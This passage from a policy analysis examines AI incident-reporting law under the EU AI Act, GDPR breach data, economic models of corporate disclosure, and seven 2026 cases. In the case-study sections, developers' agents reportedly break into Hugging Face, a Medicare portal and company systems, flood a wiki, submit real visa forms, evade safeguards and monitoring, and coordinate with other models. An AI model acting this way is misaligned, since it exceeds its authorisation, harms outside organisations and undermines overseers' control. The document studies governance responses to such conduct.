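All three explanations concern companies that know they have something to report. Often they don't know, and clearer wording or better protection will do little to get an unnoticed incident reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path to a public database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was at fault and make a record that survives before anyone decides whether to disclose it. Slow, diffuse harms to people in poor or remote places mostly drop out at these early stages. Detection is hard even for well-equipped companies. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

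Where a company does know, the first disagreement is over what it does when it's unsure. The Forum expects silence under some duties and excessive reporting under others. Those who blame the consequences expect silence in nearly every case, with the vague wording as a respectable excuse. Those who fear gaps worry less about excessive reporting than about silence. According to Sidhu and colleagues, some researchers would have companies report every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. This would mean more work for companies and for the officials who have to read the reports. Whether an unsure company reports presumably depends on which mistake would hurt it more, and that differs from law to law.

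People also disagree about whether precise rules or legal protection changes what companies do. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends both, calling for clear triggers, safe harbours (promises not to punish a company that comes forward) and credit for companies that disclose near misses. But its example of a clear trigger, "any unwanted harm to legal rights", is at least as open-ended as anything in the AI Act. The California report also recommends tight definitions, but adds that reporting works better when the reporters share an interest in the information or have a safe harbour.

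The two explanations make different predictions. If vagueness is the main obstacle, companies would report promptly under an exact duty even if it gave them no protection. If the consequences of reporting are the main obstacle, an exact duty without protection would lead to late reports with little detail, and a loosely worded duty with strong protection would work better. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that European aviation law combines a duty to report with a promise not to punish the reporter. The law's success therefore can't show which obstacle matters more unless the effects of the duty and the promise can be separated.

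The last disagreement is about governments, to which each argument applies differently than it does to companies. Nobody sues a regulator in Lisbon for damages because it received a report from Brussels, so the fear of lawsuits mostly disappears. But a government that passes on a damaging report about a domestic developer still hurts its own industry, while other countries benefit. This collective-action problem may be milder between governments than between rival companies, because governments deal with one another for decades and one that never shares can expect to receive little.

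Clear wording may matter more to officials than to developers. A company usually needs no permission to disclose its own failure, but officials do need permission to share another party's secrets, and when the law is unclear, the safe course is to keep the report to themselves. So someone could think vagueness is a minor reason for companies' silence but a major reason why officials in Brussels or Sacramento don't share the reports they receive. Those who worry about gaps see an earlier problem, because no authority can pass on an incident that its own country's list never required anyone to report.

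## When an unclear duty leads to silence and when to over-reporting

A developer that isn't sure whether the law covers an incident can send officials a report that the law doesn't require, or fail to report something it had to. The same vague wording could lead one company to report almost everything and another to report almost nothing, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### The developer's choice

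Let p be the chance that a regulator or court would later decide that the event was reportable, and q the chance that an unreported event comes to light anyway, through a victim, a journalist or an unhappy employee. F is the penalty for failing to report. C is the cost of reporting, which includes legal fees, bad press and any lawsuits the report invites. A company that stays silent pays the penalty only if the event comes to light and also turns out to have been reportable, so silence costs it p × q × F on average. It reports if

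p × q × F > C

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.3 and F is €50 million, so hiding a clearly reportable event costs €15 million on average. If C is €3 million, the company does better to report any event with p above 0.2. If C is €12 million, it does better to report only events with p above 0.8. So if p is 0.5, a company with the lower C reports the event and a company with the higher C hides it, even though both read the same law and agree on p.

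The cost C needs some care, because bad press and lawsuits may arrive even if the company says nothing. Write a for the cost of preparing the report and L for the press and lawsuits. A company that reports pays a + L for certain, while a silent one pays L only if the event comes to light. The extra cost of reporting is therefore

C = a + (1 − q) × L

If a is €0.2 million, L is €4 million and q is 0.3, C is €3 million. If q doubles to 0.6, C falls to €1.8 million and the expected penalty for hiding a clearly reportable event rises to €30 million, so the company reports anything with p above 0.06. Better detection encourages reporting both by raising the expected penalty for silence and by lowering the cost of reporting relative to silence.

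### What a precise rule changes

A precise rule sets p to either 0 or 1. As long as C is below €15 million, the company reports every event the rule covers and stops reporting the rest. To see how much difference this makes, suppose there are 100 events with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 50 of them turn out to be reportable.

| | Reports sent | Reports the law required | Required reports missing |
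|---|---|---|---|
| Vague duty, C = €3 million | 80 | 48 | 2 |
| Vague duty, C = €12 million | 20 | 18 | 32 |
| Precise duty, either cost | 50 | 50 | 0 |

When reporting is expensive, a precise rule brings in 32 reports that officials would otherwise never see. When reporting is cheap, the rule brings in only two and mainly stops 32 reports that the law didn't require. Some of those 32 might be near misses that officials would like to know about, so a regulator of companies that can report cheaply could reasonably prefer the vague duty.

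Lowering the cost C would increase required reports nearly as much as making the wording precise. If legal protection cut C from €12 million to €3 million and the wording stayed vague, required reports would rise from 18 to 48, compared with 50 under the precise rule. Officials would also have to read 32 unnecessary reports.

The precise rule works this well only if its drafters set the reporting threshold in the right place, which is hard for incidents nobody has seen before. It also fails if C is above €15 million, because the company then hides even events it knows it must report. California's law may have this problem, because its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. With q at 0.3, the expected penalty is at most $300,000, and a large company's legal bill for one incident could easily exceed that. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is much higher for a big developer, though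 actual fines may fall far below it.

### Reputation, and countries without a penalty

Companies also dislike being caught keeping secrets, whether or not the law required them to speak. Let R be the reputational loss if the silence comes to light. The company now reports if

q × (pF + R) > C

If R is €20 million, a company with C at €12 million now reports any event with p above 0.4, including the toss-up event it would have hidden before. A company with C at €3 million reports everything, even events that the law clearly doesn't cover, because the reputational risk alone costs it €6 million on average. A precise rule therefore wouldn't end its over-reporting.

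If a country has no penalty, F is zero and the condition becomes q × R > C, which does not depend on p. The company with the lower cost then reports everything and the company with the higher cost reports nothing, however carefully the legislature defines "serious". Schwab and colleagues' survey showed that this situation is common.

The conclusion that wording is irrelevant without a penalty is a bit too strong, because R may depend on the wording. A headline saying that a company broke the law is worse for it than one saying it kept quiet about something it may not have had to report. If R is €20 million for breaching a clear duty and €5 million for silence when the duty is unclear, clear wording raises the expected reputational loss from €1.5 million to €6 million. That is enough to change the decision of the company with C at €3 million, but not that of the company with C at €12 million.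 So a precise duty without fines can still do some good if journalists or customers are paying attention.

Silence is usually safer for a developer when the harm occurs in another country. Suppose an American developer's agent damages a company's records in Canada, which has no penalty for silence. The Canadian company may never work out what happened, and its government has no access to the developer's logs. The chance of detection, q, can matter more than the size of the fine. Even with a penalty of €50 million, if q falls from 0.3 to 0.06, hiding a clearly reportable event costs only €3 million on average, and the company whose reporting cost, C, is €3 million no longer gains anything by reporting.

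### Earlier work on uncertain law and self-reporting

Economists have known for about forty years that vague law can lead people to do either more or less than the law requires. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, considered people who must choose how much risk to impose on others without knowing how much a court will allow. The main published version of the argument is Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

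One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected fire damage is €10 million and the railway has a 50% chance of having to pay for it. Spending €1 million on better equipment would cut the damage to €9 million. If the chance of liability stays at 50%, the equipment saves the railway only €0.5 million, so it doesn't buy it. But if the equipment also makes a court less likely to find the railway careless, and the chance of liability drops to 35%, the railway's expected bill falls from €5 million to €3.15 million. The equipment now saves the railway €1.85 million, and the railway may go on to spend more on safety than the damage it prevents.

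In general, let G be the chance that a court finds the railway's level of risk unlawful, g the rate at which that chance rises as the railway takes more risk, H the expected harm and H′ the rate at which the harm rises. At the level of risk that is best for society, the railway has an incentive to take more risk if

(1 − G) × H′ > g × H

and an incentive to be too careful if the inequality runs the other way. The left side is the added harm the railway expects to get away with, and the right side is the added danger of having to pay for everything.

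Calfee and Craswell also found that the effect of uncertainty depends heavily on the penalty for a slight violation. If a slight violation makes the railway liable for all the damage, it may be too careful. If the railway pays only for the harm beyond what lawful behaviour would have caused, uncertainty always makes it too careless. Something similar probably holds for a developer deciding which doubtful events to report. Heavy fines for honest misjudgments would lead to many unnecessary reports, while a regulator that forgives such mistakes will probably receive fewer reports of borderline incidents.

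Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied people who can report their own harmful acts to the authorities. The law can get them to do so by setting the penalty for reporting slightly below the average penalty for staying silent. For example, a company that knows it is liable would rather pay €14 million for certain than run a 30% risk of paying €50 million, which averages €15 million. Kaplow and Shavell find that this saves the authorities the effort of detecting people who report themselves, and that those people face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

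This reasoning assumes that the company knows it has done something punishable. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the law applies, silence costs it €7.5 million on average, so it would do better to stay silent than to report and pay a €14 million penalty. A vague law therefore has to offer a lower penalty to companies that come forward than a clear law does. Kaplow and Shavell considered penalties for the harmful act itself, whereas AI reporting laws punish the failure to report, but the company makes the same kind of comparison in both cases.

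Developers who ask for clear rules may sincerely want clarity, even if they would also like a short list of reportable incidents. In a later paper, *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that large, well-advised companies will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. According to their 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, uncertainty hurts firms when regulators are more likely to pursue larger violations. A new regulator with a small staff will probably concentrate on the worst cases, so developers may have this reason to want clear rules.

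According to *Probabilistic Compliance*, lower uncertainty tends to make companies take more compliant positions, but the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. Regulators can counter this decline by clarifying the law or by repeating that it remains ambiguous. For AI, the decline would mean that a vague duty works best when it is new. In its first year, nobody knows what the AI Office will tolerate, and companies may report doubtful cases to be safe. A few years later, law firms will have seen many incidents go unpunished and will advise clients to report less.

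### What the model leaves out

In the model, a company cares only about its average costs. Many companies would pay extra to avoid a small chance of a huge fine, and Calfee and Craswell show that this risk aversion pushes people towards too much compliance. But reporting is also risky, because nobody knows beforehand how many lawsuits it will bring. A company that fears the lawsuits more than the fine could therefore report less as it becomes more cautious.

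A frontier developer also deals with the same regulators year after year. If it hides an incident and they find out, they may doubt what it says about its next model. R can include some of this, but a company that expects to need the AI Office's goodwill for a decade has further reasons to report, which a calculation for a single incident misses. Some employees will think that a hospital whose records the company's agent damaged ought to know, and they may tell someone if the company doesn't.

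The model also takes p as given, although the company partly controls it by choosing how thoroughly to investigate. It counts a report with almost no information as a success.

### Data breaches under the GDPR

The GDPR is a useful test case because its 72-hour deadline is precise but its threshold for reporting is vague. A company must report a personal data breach unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Two companies could easily disagree about whether a lost laptop or a misdirected email meets that test. The wording favours reporting, since a company that can't decide has to report. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover.

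DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports an average of 443 breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to 27 January 2026, up 22% from the year before. The firm doesn't know what caused the rise, but suggests that more cyberattacks and newer laws that have drawn companies' attention to reporting may have contributed. The national figures, some extrapolated from part of the year, differ widely.

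| Country | Notifications in the year | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 39,773 | 223.8 |
| Denmark | 9,982 | 167.1 |
| Ireland | 5,906 | 112.9 |
| Poland | 19,065 | 49.3 |
| Germany | 34,467 | 41.0 |
| France | 9,335 | 13.7 |
| Belgium | 1,218 | 10.2 |
| Italy | 2,465 | 4.0 |
| Romania | 249 | 1.4 |

The Netherlands reports about 160 times as many breaches per person as Romania and 22 times as many as neighbouring Belgium. At the Dutch rate, Italy would have sent more than 136,000 notifications instead of about 2,500. The ranking is also fairly stable, since none of the ten countries with the highest rates moved more than two places from the previous year.

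Some of the gap has ordinary explanations. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland and Luxembourg and report breaches there that affect customers elsewhere. The Netherlands has required companies to report data breaches since 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, so Dutch companies have had more practice. Companies in a more digital economy also have more data to lose. But Dutch companies are unlikely to lose personal data 22 times as often as Belgian ones.

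Fines don't explain the gap either. Italian GDPR fines since 2018 total about €277 million and Danish ones under €1 million, according to DLA Piper, and in Denmark only the courts can impose them. Yet Danish companies report breaches about 40 times as often per head as Italian ones. This is weak evidence about penalties for silence, because most large GDPR fines punish other violations. Still, a regulator's general reputation for toughness doesn't seem to make companies report more.

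The model can produce different reporting rates under the same legal text, but it does not easily explain the 55-fold gap between the Netherlands and Italy. In the example of 100 events, the company with the lower cost sends 80 reports and the one with the higher cost sends 20, a fourfold gap. For cost alone to produce a 55-fold gap, C in Italy would have to be about €14.8 million, just below the point at which companies report nothing, which would be a strange coincidence. It seems more likely that many companies in the low-reporting countries never weigh up whether to report, because they don't notice the breach, don't know about the duty or assume that nobody will find out. A clearer definition of "risk" would do little to change how often these companies report.

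It is harder to say which countries report the right amount. DLA Piper describes regulators as "inundated" with notifications and keen to focus on the serious ones, which suggests over-reporting in countries like the Netherlands. Under-reporting is harder to measure, because nobody can count the breaches that companies keep secret, and the low national rates are only indirect evidence. DLA Piper also describes a German regulator that fined a telecoms company €30 million for weak security after an outside tip, without any breach notification. The case shows that q isn't zero, though it doesn't show that the company hid anything.

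Even so, the figures suggest that the same legal text can lead to different practices in different countries. The AI Act's duty for high-risk systems will also rely mostly on national authorities once there are systems for it to cover, and companies in different countries may interpret "serious" as differently as they interpret "risk". Consistency is easier for general-purpose models because reports go to a single AI Office, which can give every developer the same answer.

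### The proposal to report fewer breaches

The EU is considering a higher threshold for reporting data breaches. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments whose AI part became law in July 2026. The rest would change the GDPR so that companies notify regulators only of breaches "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025), and would extend the deadline to 96 hours. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, would supply a common template and a list of examples.

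According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, the Board and the data-protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions support the higher threshold and longer deadline, which they think would reduce the administrative burden without weakening protection. Regulators rarely ask for fewer reports, so their support is fairly good evidence that many of the present reports are of little use to them.

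The longer deadline probably matters less than the threshold. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects it to make "very little difference for most companies", because a first report is bound to lack detail whether a company has three days or four.

National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), they kept the higher threshold and the 96-hour deadline, but replaced the Commission's single EU reporting portal with a separate entry point in each member state. Their text also includes clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. As of late November, the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so negotiations on the final law were still pending, according to Gen Temizer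 Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The 72-hour rule and the lower threshold therefore still apply.

The new trigger would be as open to interpretation as the old one, because "likely" and "high" are both matters of judgment. It would mainly lower p for breaches of moderate seriousness. The Board's list of examples could improve legal certainty more, because a company whose breach matches an example would know that p is close to 1.

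The higher threshold could also raise C. The GDPR already requires companies, with some exceptions, to tell the people affected when a breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. A company can now notify the regulator of a lesser breach without writing to its customers. Under the new threshold, notifying the regulator would come close to admitting that it must write to them too. A company unsure whether its breach is "high risk" would then be less likely to be penalised for keeping quiet, and reporting would cost it more. The Dutch regulator might welcome the drop in reports, but the Romanian one, which received 249 in a year, has far fewer to lose.

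## What developers reported after the AI incidents of 2026

National regulators receive hundreds of data-breach notifications a day, enough to compare countries. There is much less evidence on AI incidents, and most of it comes from seven cases that became public between July and November 2026, four involving OpenAI, two Anthropic and one Google. In each case, the developer's agents reportedly acted on another organisation's computers in ways nobody had asked for.

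| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Whom the developer told | Duty that applied | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | European Commission, before OpenAI went public | Article 55(1)(c), if the incident was "serious" | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | Before 30 July | By 30 July | European Commission, before Anthropic went public | Article 55(1)(c), if "serious" | Anthropic, 30 July |
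| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Weeks before September, according to Reuters | European Commission, by 7 September | Article 55(1)(c), if "serious" | Outside researchers, 4 September |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems | May | Unclear; OpenAI disputes part of the account | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | Article 55(1)(c), if "serious" | Outside researchers, 11 September |
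| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | No Australian AI law | The prime minister, 24 September |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | Nearly two months before it became public | Unclear | Unclear | Article 55(1)(c), if "serious" | Google, after a newspaper asked |
| Anthropic model submits 20 US visa applications | May and August | By October | US government, by October | No clear federal duty | Anthropic, October |

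### Hugging Face and Anthropic's three break-ins

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, according to a letter from the office of Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who has been questioning OpenAI. OpenAI first admitted that its own models were responsible on 21 July, according to a later letter to the company from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

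A European Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public" and would send more information, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies evidently told the Commission despite the vague wording of Article 55.

OpenAI had little to gain from silence, though, because the victim had already gone public and OpenAI could only hope to hide whose agents had done it. In the earlier arithmetic, q was close to 1, so C fell to little more than the €0.2 million cost of preparing a report. At that cost, almost any reporting duty, however badly drafted, would produce a report.

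Anthropic's case is better evidence, because no outsider seems to have reported those break-ins first. But Anthropic reported them nine days after OpenAI's admission, when journalists were looking for similar cases.

It is less clear whether anyone told the US federal authorities about the Hugging Face incident. The National (2026) asked the FBI, the White House's cyber office and OpenAI. The FBI declined to comment, and the other two had not replied by 23 July.

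### Incidents that outsiders brought to light

DSEwiki is an old German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that AI agents had left there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

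On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when it arrived, according to Fortune (2026). The date matters because if OpenAI sent the report in August, it told its regulator about an embarrassing and legally doubtful event that nobody else had noticed, but if it sent the report on 6 September, the event was already in the news.

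Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki at all. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said on 18 September that it hadn't, apparently relying on an earlier Euractiv story. The table follows the Commission's confirmation, which is more direct evidence.

The clearest case of a missing report involves RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent security researchers wrote on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI answered that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report.

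Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly. That's plausible, but OpenAI also had a simpler reason not to file a report, since it didn't accept the researchers' account. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, the reporting period also starts only when a developer knows that its model was involved, so a long investigation can delay the deadline.

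According to Fischer and Presta, Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside lab ran, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked it for comment.

Anthropic, by contrast, volunteered a second case in October. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the model submitted the real form on the State Department's website. The model sent 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the department processed none of them and said its systems had remained secure. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, although this was probably the least harmful of the seven cases and no law clearly required a report.

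### The Australian Medicare portal

Outsiders can follow the Australian case almost day by day. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline.

Early on Friday 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use to look up spending under Australia's public health insurance scheme. It took both public and non-public data.

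Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the non-public data consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. The article dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), a news agency report, gives 18 July, which is presumably a mistake because the tabled documents contradict it.

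OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident at first. After the Hugging Face break-in, it reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and by 12 August its security team had written up the incident internally.

At 2.42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified and used, and offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff found the email during a daily sweep of the inbox at 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, about 35 hours after it arrived.

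After the weekend, the agency's cybersecurity team began checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. Gallagher said officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

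The Australian public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. According to the documents, 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew of it, 29 between its internal write-up and the email, nine inside the Australian government, and five between the prime minister's office learning of it and the announcement. The documents give only the latest date by which OpenAI knew, so its share of the delay could be longer.

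A reporting deadline could not have shortened the 54 days, because it can't start until the developer notices something, but a duty to search test records for incidents might have. A limit of 15 days from discovery, like California's, would have brought the email forward to 27 August at the latest, provided the breach was the kind of incident that had to be reported. A named office with someone on duty would have saved much of the nine days, at almost no cost to anyone.

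Australia had no AI safety law, so the case isn't evidence that vague law discourages developers from reporting. Albanese complained about both the delay and the way OpenAI had sent the notice. The case does show how much it matters who receives the notice, and a law can name the recipient exactly even when a serious incident is hard to define.

The government's response may also influence other developers. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", but a taskforce is examining whether anyone committed a crime. On 10 November the government announced it would require frontier developers to report incidents promptly, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Until that becomes law, developers that find a similar breach in their records must decide whether to report it voluntarily, having seen that doing so can start a criminal inquiry.

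### Did the EU definition cover these events?

Experts disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable. Bastians and Herbosch think it was, but Fischer and Presta, citing Bastians and Herbosch's article, write that the Act's definition arguably wouldn't cover the attack. Going through the four harms in Article 3(49) shows how both conclusions are possible.

Nobody died or fell ill. Nobody has reported serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a short outage wouldn't qualify. The remaining criteria are harm to property and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

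Hugging Face presumably spent money finding out what the agents had touched and repairing it, which could be called harm to property. But the harm has to be serious, and Arnold and Llerena found little financial damage when they examined the case under American law. A developer's lawyer could easily argue that a few weeks of engineers' time is not serious enough.

The argument from fundamental rights is more interesting, because that item lacks the word "serious". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and the GDPR imposes obligations on companies for that purpose. If the agents reached the personal data of people in the EU, the break-in arguably led to an infringement of those obligations, even if it affected only a few people. But the GDPR requires companies to take appropriate security measures, so a company can suffer a break-in without having infringed anything.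 According to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported rogue attacks also exposed no personal data.

The Hugging Face break-in probably wasn't a serious incident under the text of Article 3(49) alone. It fairly easily counts as one under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, which include cybersecurity breaches. The Commission's own AI Office enforces the reporting duty, so a developer that ignored the guidelines would have to pay for a lawsuit and hope that a court overruled its regulator. Not reporting was therefore riskier in practice than the article's text suggests.

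The definition would be irrelevant if the Act didn't apply to the break-ins at all. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't, because the break-ins happened during tests and the Act has a research exemption, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The exemption covers the research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". It could be disputed whether a test of an unreleased model still counts as laboratory testing when it ends on another company's servers. However, the Act describes real-world testing as a trial for gathering data about a system's intended use, which isn't a natural description of an escape.

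The case for reporting the wiki is much weaker. Its 17,000 posts injured nobody, interrupted nothing critical, and can hardly have done serious damage to a site that almost no one used. Even the guidelines may not support reporting it, because many wikis let anyone edit them and posting on one isn't obviously a breach. The Next Web similarly argues that the Code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that neither category neatly fits a wiki full of agents' messages. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report.

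The letter from Senator Blumenthal's office about the episode objects mainly to agents evading OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring and using public websites to coordinate, rather than to any damage. Article 3(49) defines reportable incidents by the harm they cause, so a regulator can learn a lot about a model from an event of this kind even if it is not reportable.

### The American thresholds

The American state laws produced a more uniform result. California's officials said that the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout has clearly met any of the state definitions. Nobody has been hurt, and the damage in every known case appears to be a tiny fraction of a billion dollars.

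In October the White House's new AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately. According to Hoefer, it then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The task force's terms "immediately" and "incidents involving their models" are about as vague as anything in the AI Act. The requirement is also much broader than California's list and seems to cover all seven cases.

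### The AI Office asks for more

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks of gaining its enforcement powers on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. In one set, the Office asked leading developers about security, independent model evaluation, and how they monitor models after release.

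Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in October without naming the recipients. Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic and that the Commission was investigating both over the break-ins, according to Constantin. The two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the requests.

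Both companies would count as having reported early, but the AI Office apparently couldn't learn what it needed from their reports. Article 55 requires "relevant information", and neither side can tell from that when a report is complete. The Code lists a report's contents more specifically, and the AI Office might have needed fewer follow-up questions if it had insisted on each item. It's also possible that the companies knew what the AI Office wanted and preferred to wait for a formal request.

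The AI Office has other ways to learn about incidents. It runs an anonymous channel for people who work with model developers, which should make hidden incidents more likely to be discovered. Companies that build products on a developer's model can also complain to the Office. Outside victims have fewer options because, according to Help Net Security, the Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. The owner of a hijacked wiki, for example, would have to write to the Office informally.

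### OpenAI's explanations and its new framework

OpenAI attributed its delay in reporting the Medicare breach to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It apologised to Australia in late September, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before its investigation ended. At a parliamentary inquiry in October, it admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

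The choice of mailbox may have an innocent explanation. Under OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, staff who find a flaw in someone else's software generally report it through whatever channel that organisation provides, preferably a security email address. Services Australia had such an address, and the email was about a "security vulnerability", so OpenAI's security team probably treated the matter as a bug report. That would be the right procedure for a researcher who had only noticed a flaw, but OpenAI's agent had already used it to gain access.

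OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on the external reporting of "critical safety incidents", the term used in California's law. If staff read the term as narrowly as California defines it, neither the Medicare breach nor the wiki would have qualified, leaving only the bug-report procedure. This is a guess about what happened inside the company, but if it is right, the company adopted a narrow legal definition as its own standard for what is worth reporting.

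OpenAI's answers to Congress are harder to explain innocently. Casar and another congressman, Pat Ryan, wrote to the company on 10 August and asked, among other things, whether it knew of cases similar to Hugging Face. OpenAI replied on 31 August, but Ryan said it had refused to answer their questions, according to Fortune. In a follow-up letter of 2 September, Representative Casar's office (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. By 31 August, OpenAI's security team had already written up the Medicare breach, and if Reuters is right, its leadership also knew about the wiki. A letter from two members of Congress doesn't compel an answer, so OpenAI didn't breach any reporting duty. But the question was clear, and OpenAI could have answered it without guidance on what "serious" means.

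On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, its term for models doing things it didn't intend. The framework covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to KBIA. These triggers depend on what the model did, not on whether anyone was harmed. They would have covered the wiki, which the AI Act probably doesn't cover, and they are far wider than the American state definitions. OpenAI disclosed six more cases around the same time, according to ITPro.

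The framework sets limits of 6 and 12 business days, but no fixed time for complex cases. Roughly 20 business days passed between OpenAI's write-up of the Medicare breach and its email. A 12-day limit would have shortened that delay by more than a week, unless OpenAI had classed the case as complex, which it might well have done, since it spent a month validating the facts. Officials often most need early notice of the incidents that take longest to understand. Letting developers send a first notice saying they don't yet know what happened would solve this, and the EU rules already allow incomplete first reports.

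OpenAI can also change the framework whenever it likes, and nobody can fine it for being late.

### How the cases bear on the three explanations

Vagueness about who should receive reports and what they should contain seems to have done more damage than vagueness about what triggers the duty to report. People who blame vague wording can point to RubyGems, where OpenAI filed nothing and the law doesn't make clear whether it had to, and to OpenAI's own statement that it was "past time" to define standards for disclosure. But the most doubtful duty in the table still led to reports on Hugging Face, on Anthropic's break-ins and eventually on the wiki. If anything, the wiki looks like the over-reporting that a vague duty can cause when reporting takes little effort, since the press had already written about it by the time anyone confirmed a report.

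The incidents give more support to the worry that precise lists leave things out. California's definition, which uses numerical thresholds, appears to have excluded every case, while the EU's loose definition brought at least three cases to the Commission. But California's list is narrow as well as precise. A broad but precise rule, covering every case in which a model gets into a computer without the owner's permission, would have included the Hugging Face, Medicare and Gemini incidents and Anthropic's three break-ins.

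Even that rule, which sounds comprehensive, would have missed the other three of the seven cases. Anyone may submit a visa form, and perhaps anyone could post on the wiki. If the agents only attempted to exploit RubyGems, they never gained access. A drafter working in early 2026 would have had no particular reason to think of a dormant wiki. A further category for conduct that evades the developer's monitoring would cover the wiki but would bring back some vagueness.

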